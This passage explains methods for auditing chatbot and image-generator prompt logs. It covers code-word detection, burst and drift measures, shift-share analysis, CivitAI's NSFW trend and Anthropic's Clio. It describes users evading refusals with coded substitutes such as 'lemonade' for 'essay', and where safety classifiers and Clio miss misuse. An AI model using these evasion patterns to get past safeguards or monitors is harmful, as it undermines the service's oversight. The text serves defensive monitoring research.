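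Sasse and colleagues also built a system that computes an embedding for every post, finds the nearest neighbour of each post containing a known term, and has a language model extract dog whistles from those neighbours. On the tweets, one version found 60% of the remaining terms, but only about 1 in 106 of its suggestions was correct. The language models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably make fewer wrong suggestions.

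The system still struggled with emoji, phrases that have many innocent uses, and recent terms. Recent terms are the most serious problem for an audit because an auditor is least likely to know them already.

An auditor who knows only a few coded terms can try to find more by searching in rounds. Wan and colleagues wanted to find coded complaints in about 118,000 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses. They started with 23 examples from news reports and social media, and found 19 more by reading 5,391 restaurant reviews. From these they compiled a dictionary of 100 coded expressions and searched all the reviews for them. They read the matches, added any new codes to the dictionary, and searched again until a round produced nothing new. They also added entries from an existing dictionary of sound-alike words. They ended up with 900 coded reviews.

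This works because people who use one code often use another in the same review. The search will miss a group whose codes never appear beside the known ones, even if it continues until a round finds nothing new. Wan and colleagues partly got around this by adding a search that needs no known terms. They read reviews whose English machine translation still contained romanised Chinese, a sign that the translation had failed.

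Separating the coded uses of a known term from its innocent ones is a different task from discovering the code. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit and US congressional records for 340 known dog whistles, then used a language model to sort the results. An auditor could do the same with "lemonade", but only after discovering that it is a code.

Known terms also go out of date. Zhu, Gong and colleagues point out that when a platform bans a code, its users can invent another. If the homework chatbot starts to refuse requests for "lemonade", the pupils will notice within a day and may switch to "orange squash". A provider that quietly counts a code can study it for longer than one that blocks it, but it also lets the misuse continue.

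When people switch to a new code, the old code's contexts can still help to find it, because "orange squash" will probably also appear before "about the water cycle, 200 words". Zhu, Gong and colleagues expect their method to withstand some deliberate evasion because people who also disguised the context might no longer understand each other. They could not test this, because they had no data from people known to be using codes only to escape detection.

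### Language models as code detectors

A language model can look for codes without a list of known terms. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 English posts (1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts). Two trained annotators independently decided whether each post contained a code and marked the coded expression. They classified the expression only afterwards, so it could count as a code without fitting the classification scheme. They agreed well on which posts were coded (kappa 0.85) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

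Each model received the same instructions and four examples, either alone, with the new scheme, or with one of four older schemes. Firoozfar and colleagues also tested four methods that use no language model. Two learned from labelled posts, one using weights for words and the other using short sequences of characters. The remaining two used word embeddings.

They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items that the method finds):

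F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures for posts are the average of the F1 scores for coded and uncoded posts. The last column gives the share of coded expressions that the model marked. Arrows show the change from no scheme to the new scheme.

| Method | F1 for posts | Recall for expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec similarity to known terms | 0.509 | not reported |
| Position in a network of word embeddings | 0.564 | not reported |
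| Character sequences | 0.667 | not reported |
| Word weights (logistic regression) | 0.677 | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 → 0.822 | 0.534 → 0.589 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 → 0.830 | 0.618 → 0.660 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 → 0.839 | 0.483 → 0.623 |

All three language models beat all four other methods, even without a scheme. The scheme helped GPT-5.4 the most, mainly on Bluesky, where its F1 rose from 0.746 to 0.880. On TikTok, its F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.820. With the scheme, GPT-5.4 also marked more expressions wrongly, and its precision for expressions fell from 0.791 to 0.707.

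GPT-5.4 did worse with two of the older schemes than with no scheme, perhaps because a partial list of codes leads a model to overlook the kinds that are not on it.

Flagging a post that contains a code is easier than identifying the code. With the new scheme, GPT-5.4 flagged 95% of the posts that contained rule-based codes, such as shifted letters, but marked only 45% of the rule-based expressions themselves. An auditor needs the exact expression to search for it in the rest of the log.

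The sample was very different from a prompt log. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately included many posts with suspicious terms, and 44.8% of the final sample was coded. Among the restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues read, the share was only 0.35%. The rate in a general prompt log is unknown but surely much closer to 0.35% than to 44.8%, so an auditor should not expect the same F1 scores there. Choosing posts by suspicious terms may also have made the test easier, since it favours codes that resemble ones researchers already knew.

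Firoozfar and colleagues then gave the same models 800 of Wan and colleagues' Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, without adapting the scheme to Chinese.

| Model | F1 for reviews | Recall for expressions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.443 → 0.567 | 0.091 → 0.241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.496 → 0.672 | 0.121 → 0.360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 → 0.807 | 0.357 → 0.616 |

The scheme helped all three models again, which is good evidence that it describes more than English social media. GPT-5.4 still flagged only 42% of the coded reviews. The smaller GPT-5-mini found 80% in Wan and colleagues' own test, which used a different selection of the reviews.

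The instructions may explain much of this gap. Wan and colleagues defined coded language broadly and gave examples of Chinese codes. Firoozfar and colleagues told the models to flag an expression only if its hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. Whether "not tasty" meets that test is debatable. The pupils' use of "lemonade" would probably fail it, because asking for an essay is not sensitive on most services. An auditor should therefore include the service's own rules in the instructions.

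### Being understood and being detected

Whoever uses a code has to balance two aims, since a disguise that fools a detector may also confuse the intended reader. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Algospeak is language that people alter so that other people will understand it but automatic moderation will not. If d is the amount of alteration, the share of readers who still understand the message is roughly:

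U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers understand a message, and α determines how sharply understanding falls around that point. The value of β depends on what the writer and readers already share. For classmates who agreed on the code, β might be 3. If α is 1.5, 82% of them would understand a message with an alteration of 2, compared with 18% of strangers with a β of 1.

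Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways, to five degrees, making 700 versions. They asked seven language models to judge whether each version was misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the original words. As the alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, and reconstruction fell in 33.

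Code words reduced performance on both tasks the most. GPT-4o-mini reconstructed the original sentence in only 40% of cases when it contained a single code word. Respellings and sound-alikes had little effect on either task, probably because the models' training data contained many typing errors and many numbers in place of letters.

A language model can read most respelt words without help, so an auditor's time is better spent on ordinary words with private meanings. The model is weakest on these, and the surrounding words offer the best evidence of what they mean.

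The study was small, and all the sentences were in English and on one subject. It also used language models in place of the people whom algospeak is meant to reach.

### From social media to prompts

None of these experiments on coded language used prompts. Their lack of human readers is less of a problem for prompts, because prompts are written for a language model.

Writers who use coded language on social media want people to understand it and machines not to, but a coded prompt must be clear enough for a machine to do the task. If the chatbot takes "lemonade" to mean a drink, the pupil gets a recipe. A coded request can therefore succeed only if the chatbot recovers more of the meaning than the safety system does, or if the rest of the prompt makes the task clear anyway. "Fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words" works for the second reason, because it includes a topic and a word limit,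 which an auditor can also find.

Research on new words suggests that a model often cannot understand a code without such help. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) asked language models to define recent Korean words. On average, 13 commercial models correctly defined 11.1% of the words that were newer than their training data, and 31.2% when given one example sentence. New Chinese words are also difficult. The best of 18 models in *CNeo-Bench* (2026) defined 68% of those tested.

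A model that reads the log for an auditor has the same weakness. It should do better with ten concordance lines than with a single prompt, although Kim and colleagues tested only one example sentence. They also left out old words with new meanings because these are hard to date, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a model would handle "lemonade".

A user can also explain a code to the chatbot, whereas explaining it in a public post would defeat its purpose. A pupil might write that "lemonade" means a school essay for the rest of the conversation. The term may never appear with that meaning in another conversation, so neither keyness nor a search from known terms would find it.

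The explanation itself is easier to find, because people introduce new terms with a limited number of phrases. Kim and colleagues used nine such phrases, including the Korean for "the neologism X", to collect possible neologisms from a large body of text. An auditor could search for phrases such as "by X I mean" and "X stands for". Most results will be innocent, since people also define terms for maths problems, games and office abbreviations. The auditor should first read explanations that come straight after a refusal or that appear in the same form from many accounts. The search fails if the user gave the explanation in an uploaded picture or in a conversation no longer in the log.

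Prompt logs also preserve failed attempts, while a social media post usually shows only the final wording. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), 26.5% of user messages in WildChat repeat an earlier request with feedback, and another 4.8% repeat it without any. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares consecutive prompts from the same session, including pairs in which the user replaced a single term.

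An auditor can apply this comparison to refusals. For each refused prompt, the auditor finds the same user's next prompt and, if only one word has changed, records the old word and the new one. At the school, the most frequent replacements might be:

| Refused word → replacement | Times | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| essay → story | 60 | 52 |
| essay → lemonade | 34 | 29 |
| essay → summary | 30 | 27 |

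"Story" and "summary" may be attempts to get around the rule or honest changes of mind. "Lemonade" is hard to explain either way unless the pupils have agreed on a meaning for it. The method doesn't require knowing any codes in advance, because it starts from the chatbot's refusals. It misses pupils who learned the code from a friend and never tried the plain word, but once the code is known, a search for "lemonade" will find their prompts.

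These methods need some adjustment for image generators. Xie and colleagues found that the most strongly associated word pairs in image prompts were mostly names, such as "norman" and "rockwell" in the Midjourney log. An auditor looking for odd collocations should remove known names first, or they will fill the top of the list. One of the three logs they studied also had no user identifiers or times, so an auditor cannot tell which prompt followed which.

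Finally, unfamiliar language is not always code. Wan and colleagues' two annotators disagreed mainly over whether a strange expression was a code or a regional dialect, and one candidate was ordinary Beijing speech. Sasse and colleagues warn that detectors may flag the language of minority communities too often, and may expose codes that vulnerable people use to protect themselves. In the school's log, a pupil who mixes two languages or writes in dialect will produce many of the same signals as a pupil who is disguising a request. Someone who knows the language or dialect should therefore read such prompts before anyone treats them as misuse.

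## Tracking changes in what users want

A change in what users want may alter only the proportions of ordinary requests, as when pupils switch from asking for explanations to asking for practice tests. To measure such a change, an auditor divides the log into periods and compares them. It is harder to tell whether a difference between periods comes from a change in what users want or from something else.

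### Cutting the log into periods

Periods of a fixed length are easy to match with outside events. Weeks work well because each contains every weekday once, whereas some ten-day periods contain two weekends and others only one. But quiet periods yield little text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) sorts WildChat's English prompts by time and divides them into 12 equal parts, because some periods held more data than others. Equal parts give equally precise figures, but their boundaries rarely fall on the day of a new model's release or the start of a school holiday.

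For each period, the auditor records how often people used each word or phrase, how many people used it, and what share of requests had each intent. A classifier or language model usually assigns the intents, and the same version should label the whole log. If the version changes between January and June, an apparent shift in intents may only reflect the new version.

Even an unchanging classifier distorts the size of a change. Suppose it recognises 80% of the requests for practice tests and wrongly counts 5% of all other requests as practice-test requests. If the true share doubles from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises only from 12.5% to 20%.

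### Sudden rises

A burst is a sudden rise in how often a word occurs. Suppose 6, 8, 7, 9, 10 and 8 pupils mention "markmole", the rival cheating program, in six successive weeks, an average of 8 per week. If pupils mention the program independently of each other, the weekly number should typically vary by about the square root of the average, or 2.8. A simple alarm goes off when the number exceeds the average by more than three times this amount, which here means 17 or more pupils. If 19 pupils mention markmole in the seventh week, the auditor should look at their prompts.

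A word with this average would set off the alarm by chance alone about once in 270 weeks, so an auditor who watches 1,500 such words should expect five or six false alarms a week. The real number will be higher because pupils in one class often ask about the same thing on the same day.

The alarm can also miss a slow rise, because the average rises along with the word's frequency. Comparing each week with a fixed earlier period solves this. More elaborate methods model a word as switching between a normal rate and a high rate, and penalize each switch. They tend not to flag a single busy day but can detect a week of moderately high numbers.

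A burst in the records can also come from copying, so counting entries by date can suggest a surge in development that didn't happen. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight websites for image models that developers advertise for harmful uses. New entries peaked in April 2025, but 62% of that month's entries were on one archive, CivArchive. Of these, 79% were copied on 24 April from CivitAI, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, the day after CivitAI tightened its content rules. On CivitAI itself, the number of new harmful models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

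### Words that move into new contexts

A word can acquire a new use without becoming more frequent. To detect this, the auditor again blanks out the word and embeds the rest of each prompt, this time using prompts from two periods. The auditor then averages the embeddings for each period. The cosine distance between the two averages (1 minus their cosine) measures how much the word's typical context has changed.

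The simplified embeddings from the search for codes have one number for drinks and one for schoolwork. If in March 5% of the uses of "lemonade" mean an essay, the average embedding is (0.95, 0.05). If in May 60% do, it is (0.4, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.60, so the distance is 0.40. To judge whether that is large, the auditor can compare it with the distance between two random halves of March's prompts.

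An average hides small changes. If the share of coded uses of "lemonade" rises from 5% to 8%, the distance between the two periods' averages is 0.0006, which nobody would notice. A better method is to group prompts with similar contexts and track each group's share. With 10,000 uses of the word in each period, a rise from 5% to 8% would be unmistakable. The auditor should group the prompts from both periods in a single run, since automatic groupings can vary between runs.

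Another method trains separate word embeddings on the prompts from each period. These embeddings are not directly comparable, so the auditor must either align them or compare each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "lemonade" might change from "juice" and "sugar" in March to "essay" and "report" in May.

A word can appear in a new context without gaining a new meaning. When a class moves from astronomy to chemistry, the words around "mercury" change, but the planet and the element are both standard senses of the word.

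### The distance between two periods

The methods so far follow one word at a time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Hicke and Tomlinson used to compare two logs, can also compare two periods of one log. Suppose the school's log contains three types of request:

| Type of request | Ordinary weeks (P) | Weeks before exams (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain something | 60% | 30% | 45% |
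| Test me | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Write something | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The formula compares each period with the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

JSD = ½ × (0.249 − 0.161 + 0) + ½ × (−0.175 + 0.257 + 0) ≈ 0.085

The result lies between 0 (identical proportions) and 1 (no type of request in common). Adding up the terms for each row shows how much each type of request contributed to the change: 0.048 for "test me", 0.037 for "explain something", and 0 for "write something". Some software reports the square root, which is 0.29 here, so an auditor should state which version they used.

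Two random samples from the same week would also differ slightly. To find out how much, the auditor can mix the prompts from both periods, split them randomly into two groups, measure the distance between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the random distances almost never reach 0.085, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the periods.

Seegmiller and Preum used a similar baseline but needed no categories. Their main measure, MAUVE, computes an embedding for every prompt, divides the embeddings into regions, and compares how often the two samples fall into each region. A score near 1 means that the samples are alike, and a score near 0 that they are very different. They compared 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others in each of these settings:

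| What differs between the samples | Comparisons | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 |
| User group (when users first appeared and how much they wrote per day) | 56 | 0.61 |
| City or region | 72 | 0.05 |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 |

The prompts clearly changed over time, and they differed more when the periods were further apart. The figure for place is so extreme that it needs checking. The study kept only English prompts, but its published example from Paris is in French, so wrong language labels may explain some of the difference between places.

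Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of comparison. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. In their example of a later prompt, the user tells the chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney. WildChat contains a cluster of such requests, so part of this trend could come from a popular template.

User groups differ from each other almost as much as time periods do. A changing mix of users could therefore explain much of the shift over time, and the study doesn't separate this effect from changes within each group.

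### New users or changed users

Suppose 10% of established users' requests are for text generation, compared with 30% of newcomers' requests. If newcomers grow from none to half of the traffic, the overall share rises from 10% to 20%, even though neither group has changed its habits. An auditor who saw only the overall share might report that users had become twice as likely to ask for generated text.

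Shift-share analysis divides such a rise into two parts. Let s be a group's share of all requests and r the rate at which it asks for text generation, with 1 and 2 marking the two periods:

change in total = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2 + Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

The first sum measures the effect of the changing mix of users, and the second measures the effect of changes within each group. In the example, the first sum is −0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 10 percentage points, and the second is 0. The newcomers have no rate in the first period, so the calculation uses their later rate for both periods.

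Usually both parts contribute. Suppose the school's figures for two terms are:

| Group | Share of requests | Rate of text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Joined before September | 80% → 50% | 10% → 16% |
| Joined since September | 20% → 50% | 30% → 34% |
| All pupils | 100% | 14% → 25% |

The total rises by 11 points. The changing mix accounts for −0.3 × 13% + 0.3 × 32% = 5.7 points, and changes within the groups account for 6 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.35 = 5.3 points. Groups should depend on something fixed, such as the date of joining. If pupils moved from "newcomer" to "established" after a month, that alone could change both groups' rates.

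The second part can still include changes in who uses the chatbot. If half of the older group never asks for text generation and those pupils leave, the group's rate doubles even though the remaining pupils behave as before. The safest check is to look only at people active in both periods. In the Bing Copilot log, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed much less than the population did.

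### How quickly a user's wording settles

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* examines how individual users change, using the WildChat requests that Zhu and colleagues had separated into tasks and reusable wording. It covers 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users, but most of the analysis concerns the 2,032 users who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days.

The study compared the opening prompt of each session with the same user's earlier ones, then counted how many different types of task and wording each user had tried. After n sessions, the averages closely fit these formulas:

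types of task ≈ 0.645n + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

After five sessions, a typical user has tried about four types of task and two types of wording. After twenty, they have tried about fourteen types of task and three or four types of wording. People keep bringing new tasks but soon settle on a few ways of asking. The differences between users showed no similar decline, so they aren't settling on the same ones.

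Users who typed "please" in their first five sessions did so in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everybody else. The study argues that early use shapes later habits. Its statistical model allowed for differences between users, but it can't fully separate the effect of early use from that of a polite temperament, because both are fixed for each person. Under either explanation, an auditor can conclude that each person's wording is fairly stable.

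If the general phrasing in a log drifts over many months, new users are a more likely cause than existing users changing their habits. This may help explain the decline in "please" that Šekrst and Karlić found between 2023 and 2025. In WildChat, the odds that a user would type "please" hardly changed over successive sessions. The evidence is weak, though, because the WildChat sessions end in May 2024.

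People's wording can become unstable again when they try a new model. In the study, 246 users who had become used to GPT-3.5 then tried GPT-4. Their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from their last prompts to GPT-3.5 about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from one another. But these users chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task.

### Changes in the product and the calendar

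A release can change users' behaviour in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what they wanted. Karnam and colleagues had unusually good data for studying this, since their 300 donors supplied complete ChatGPT histories. The 138,231 conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026, but the analysis covers only January 2023 to October 2025 because too few donors were active in the other months.

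GPT-4o described the topic of each conversation, software grouped the descriptions into 99 topics, and two researchers merged these into 40. Topic shares differed greatly between conversations with GPT-3.5 and conversations with GPT-4o, which arrived in May 2024:

| Topic | Relative change in share |
|---|---|
| Programming | −52% |
| Job search | −52% |
| Maths | −36% |
| Mental health | +19% |
| Health | +33% |
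| Role play | +186% |

Karnam and colleagues interpret this as a gradual move towards more sensitive and high-stakes uses, and suggest that users may be coming to trust the system more. That may be right, but the change could have other causes. The donors didn't all start at the same time, so the early months contain only early adopters, and the study doesn't separate them from later arrivals. Some donors may also have taken their programming questions to other tools. People checked the topic labels for 50 conversations and found 70% correct, but that sample is too small to show whether errors were equally common for both models.

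GPT-4o also brought new voice features. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken turns but only 14% of other turns, so a rise in companionship may partly reflect easier voice chat. The size of the rise also depends on the measure. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%, but companion turns rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's turns. The monthly share goes up whenever people chat more, because they have more chances to treat ChatGPT as a companion at least once.

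The model's suggestions can also influence what users write. After GPT-4o arrived, the share of conversations in which donors followed one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, but ChatGPT was also making more suggestions. An auditor who counted replies such as "yes, do that" would find a steep rise that began with the model's suggestions. Dividing the accepted suggestions by all suggestions would show whether users had become more willing to accept them.

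Other causes are easier to test for if the auditor thinks of them. At the school, they might look like this:

| Cause | Effect on the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Replies become longer, so pupils type "shorter please" | In the same week, compare pupils who have the new model with pupils who don't |
| New interface | A "Quiz me" button inserts "test me on" into the prompt | Count typed and inserted text separately |
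| Stricter refusals | 100 pupils who used to ask for an essay once now try three times, making 300 requests | Count pupils instead of requests |
| School calendar | "Test me" rises from 20% to 50% of requests before exams | Compare with the same weeks last year |

If "test me" rose from 20% to 45% before last year's exams, only five points of this year's rise need another explanation.

### The rise in explicit images on CivitAI

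Image generators raise the same problems, and CivitAI is the best-documented case. De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024), in *Civiverse*, collected records of 6,546,165 images that users posted there between October 2023 and April 2024. CivitAI rates images on a scale modelled on film ratings, from PG to XXX. The share rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73%:

| Month | Images posted | Share above PG-13 | Images above PG-13 | Other images |
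|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 405,920 | 55.2% | 224,000 | 182,000 |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 58.6% | 479,000 | 338,000 |
| April 2024 | 1,853,760 | 72.9% | 1,352,000 | 502,000 |

The number of explicit images users posted grew sixfold, while the number of other images grew less than threefold. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, extended the series with more than 40 million images and found that the "not safe for work" (NSFW) share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

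Paid requests changed in the same direction. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 4,847 "bounties", which are rewards that CivitAI users offer for an image or a customised model. By September 2024, NSFW requests made up more than half of each week's total. Bounties are better evidence of what people want than posted images, because the requester offers to pay.

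All three studies rely at least partly on CivitAI's own ratings, so they are not fully independent. The ratings come from Amazon's image-recognition software, unnamed open-source classifiers and manual reviews. Wagner and Cetinic note that such classifiers wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. If a growing share of posted images showed women, the NSFW share could rise even if the images became no more explicit. Ratings above PG-13 also cover graphic violence, so the trend doesn't reflect sexual content alone.

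The share of content counted as NSFW depends heavily on the labelling system. When Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the bounties' example images, it flagged 31% of the bounties that had images, whereas CivitAI's ratings classed 43% of all bounties as NSFW. The two systems agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), though kappa rose to 0.63 when the researchers treated R-rated images as safe. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, CivitAI's chief executive has argued that less than 20% of the site's content is "PG-13 or above". He may have been counting something other than posted images, since the lowest monthly figure in *Civiverse* is 55% for the stricter category.

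A change in how the system rated images could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. If the true share had stayed at 41%, the system would have had to start flagging about two-thirds of the images it had previously rated safe (39 of every 59). The share also rose over many months, whereas a new classifier would probably cause a sudden jump. An auditor could settle this by running one fixed classifier on a random sample of images from every month.

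The prompts could provide a second check, because CivitAI's raters didn't write them. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues split 6.1 million prompts at the commas and kept the roughly 19,000 short phrases that occurred at least 500 times. Prominent groups of these phrases described sexual content and bodies. However, the study tracked only artists' names over time, so its results show that sexual requests were common but don't confirm that they became more common.

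Counting sexual words by month would fill this gap, with two precautions. The first is to separate out negative prompts, which list things an image generator should leave out. These also contain many sexual words, so including them would count requests to avoid nudity as requests for it. The second is to remove phrases specific to one model. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues removed the quality tags that people use with Pony Diffusion, a popular model, because the tags don't describe the subject of the picture. If more people used the model, its tags would become more common in the log even if what people wanted to see hadn't changed.

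Even if the rise is real, individual users may not have come to want more explicit images. Monthly posts more than quadrupled during the period *Civiverse* covers, so many of the users were probably new. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues note that the strict rules of services such as DALL·E may drive some people to open-source alternatives. Their dataset includes times and scrambled usernames, so researchers could apply the shift-share formula to it.

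### When wording is evidence of intent

Wording is good evidence of intent when it names the task, as in "Test me on fractions", but "please" and Pony Diffusion's quality tags don't show what the user wants. General phrasing can sometimes help too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* found that users phrase requests for emotional support or company quite differently from their other requests. The difference was nearly twice as large as for random groups of the same user's sessions. For brainstorming and planning, it was only about 10% larger than for random groups, so phrasing alone would reveal little about those uses.

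Suppose "test me" becomes more common at the school among pupils who were active in both terms, the increase is larger than last year's, and there is no new button or model. If a sample of full conversations also shows pupils answering the questions, the auditor can fairly report that they want more practice tests. Without the conversations, the claim would be weaker, because a teacher might have told the class to type "test me on fractions" as homework, and the phrase would then reflect what the teacher wanted.

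Intent can also change while the wording stays the same. In March, a pupil might ask for 300 words about volcanoes as a model answer to learn from, then make the same request in May and hand in the reply as homework. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their study of bounties has a similar limit, since it records what people requested but not their motives or what they did with the result. To tell the two requests apart, the school would have to compare the chatbot's replies with the essays pupils handed in.

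## Letting a language model summarise and group conversations

Word counts become less useful as people phrase the same request in more ways. Summarise-and-cluster systems handle this variation better because they use a language model to describe the conversations, then group the descriptions. The best-documented one is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

An analyst first chooses the conversations, usually a random sample. The analyst can narrow the sample with a text search or by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe what happens next:

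1. A language model answers a question about every conversation, such as what the user is asking for overall, in at most two sentences. A program adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings.
4. A more capable model names each group. It reads 50 random answers from inside the group and the 50 closest answers from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words.
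5. The same model arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, assigns every group to one of them, and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top.

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the sum of the squared distances between the embeddings and their centres, Σ |x − c|². A sample of 100,000 conversations might be divided into 1,000 groups, which the hierarchy would combine into 100 categories and finally into 10.

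Here is what the first and fourth steps might do to four prompts from the homework chatbot:

| Prompt | Model's answer | Name of the group |
|---|---|---|
| test me on fractions | The user asked for practice questions on fractions | Create practice tests |
| quiz me about fractions | The user asked for practice questions on fractions | Create practice tests |
| fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words | The user asked for a short essay about volcanoes | Write school essays on science topics |
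| set up quizghost for my phone | The user asked for help installing an app | Solve problems with phones and apps |

The first two prompts are correctly grouped together. The third may join them, because the model's input also includes the chatbot's reply, which shows that "lemonade" produced an essay. The analyst would learn that pupils are getting essays, but not that they have a code word for it. The fourth prompt would lose its most important word, "quizghost", before the grouping begins, because the instructions forbid proper nouns in open-ended answers to protect privacy.

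Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Of this, $45.00 was for answering the question about each conversation, so the cost depends mainly on the amount of text. They assume 1,000 tokens per conversation, and a log full of pasted contracts would cost far more to process.

### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues first checked individual steps by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged the summaries accurate for 93 of the 100 conversations chosen at random and 98 of the 100 flagged by safety tools. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the requests in a long conversation about several topics. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and judged about 3% to be wrong, often only slightly.

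The researchers then tested summarising and grouping as a single process. They had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and grouped these without the topic names. The researchers then supplied the names, and Clio assigned each group to one of the topics. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

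Accuracy fell to 84% on another 19,488 artificial conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude's tendency to avoid such topics lowered the quality of the test conversations, and that some topics overlapped. Both explanations are plausible, but the error rate was still nearly three times as high on the material that matters most in a misuse audit.

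The test was also easier than an audit. It gave Clio the topic names, which an auditor looking for new misuse would not have, and about a thousand conversations on each topic, while a new misuse may appear in only ten. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without the names and inspected the results without calculating a score. Most of the categories made sense. For example, the largest one for requests about cheating in school was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". However, many conversations about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where few analysts would look for them.

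### Searching for misuse

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the aggregation thresholds that otherwise hide groups with too few accounts or conversations, and it can link the results to individual accounts. When a group looks suspicious, authorised staff read the conversations before taking any action.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Anthropic removed accounts. In the first, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic in order to produce spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together. In the second, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts came from people reselling access to Claude.

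Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations related to politics or voting, and staff examined the groups Clio made from them. Most of the election-related activity they removed involved ordinary campaigning tasks that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

Clio can also expose errors in safety classifiers. A model rated each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

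The groups on which the two measures disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so many personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

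This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, which is a reasonable approximation because they correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of the 200 conversations checked by hand. But if the model and the classifiers both rate "fresh lemonade about volcanoes" as harmless, the group will not stand out.

### Would string matching have missed these cases?

Tamkin and colleagues state that several of the abuse attempts would have evaded simpler string matching. They report no test of this, and their descriptions of the cases only partly support it.

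The role-play accounts used an "identical complex prompt structure". A list of frequent word sequences, with the number of accounts that used each, would have found these prompts if they shared long stretches of wording, but could have missed them if they shared only a layout. The accounts behind the search engine spam may have worded their requests differently, but they all asked about one topic, and the words for that topic could have stood out in a keyness comparison that counts accounts. The resellers produced so much traffic that the account and time fields alone might have been enough to find them.

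The claim is most convincing for exact matching, where an analyst searches for a known string. Corpus methods are a stronger alternative because they tolerate some variation and don't require the analyst to know the string in advance. Anthropic could test them by running both kinds of method on the same week of traffic and having staff investigate the top hundred leads from each, without knowing which method produced which lead.

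### Questions from outside researchers

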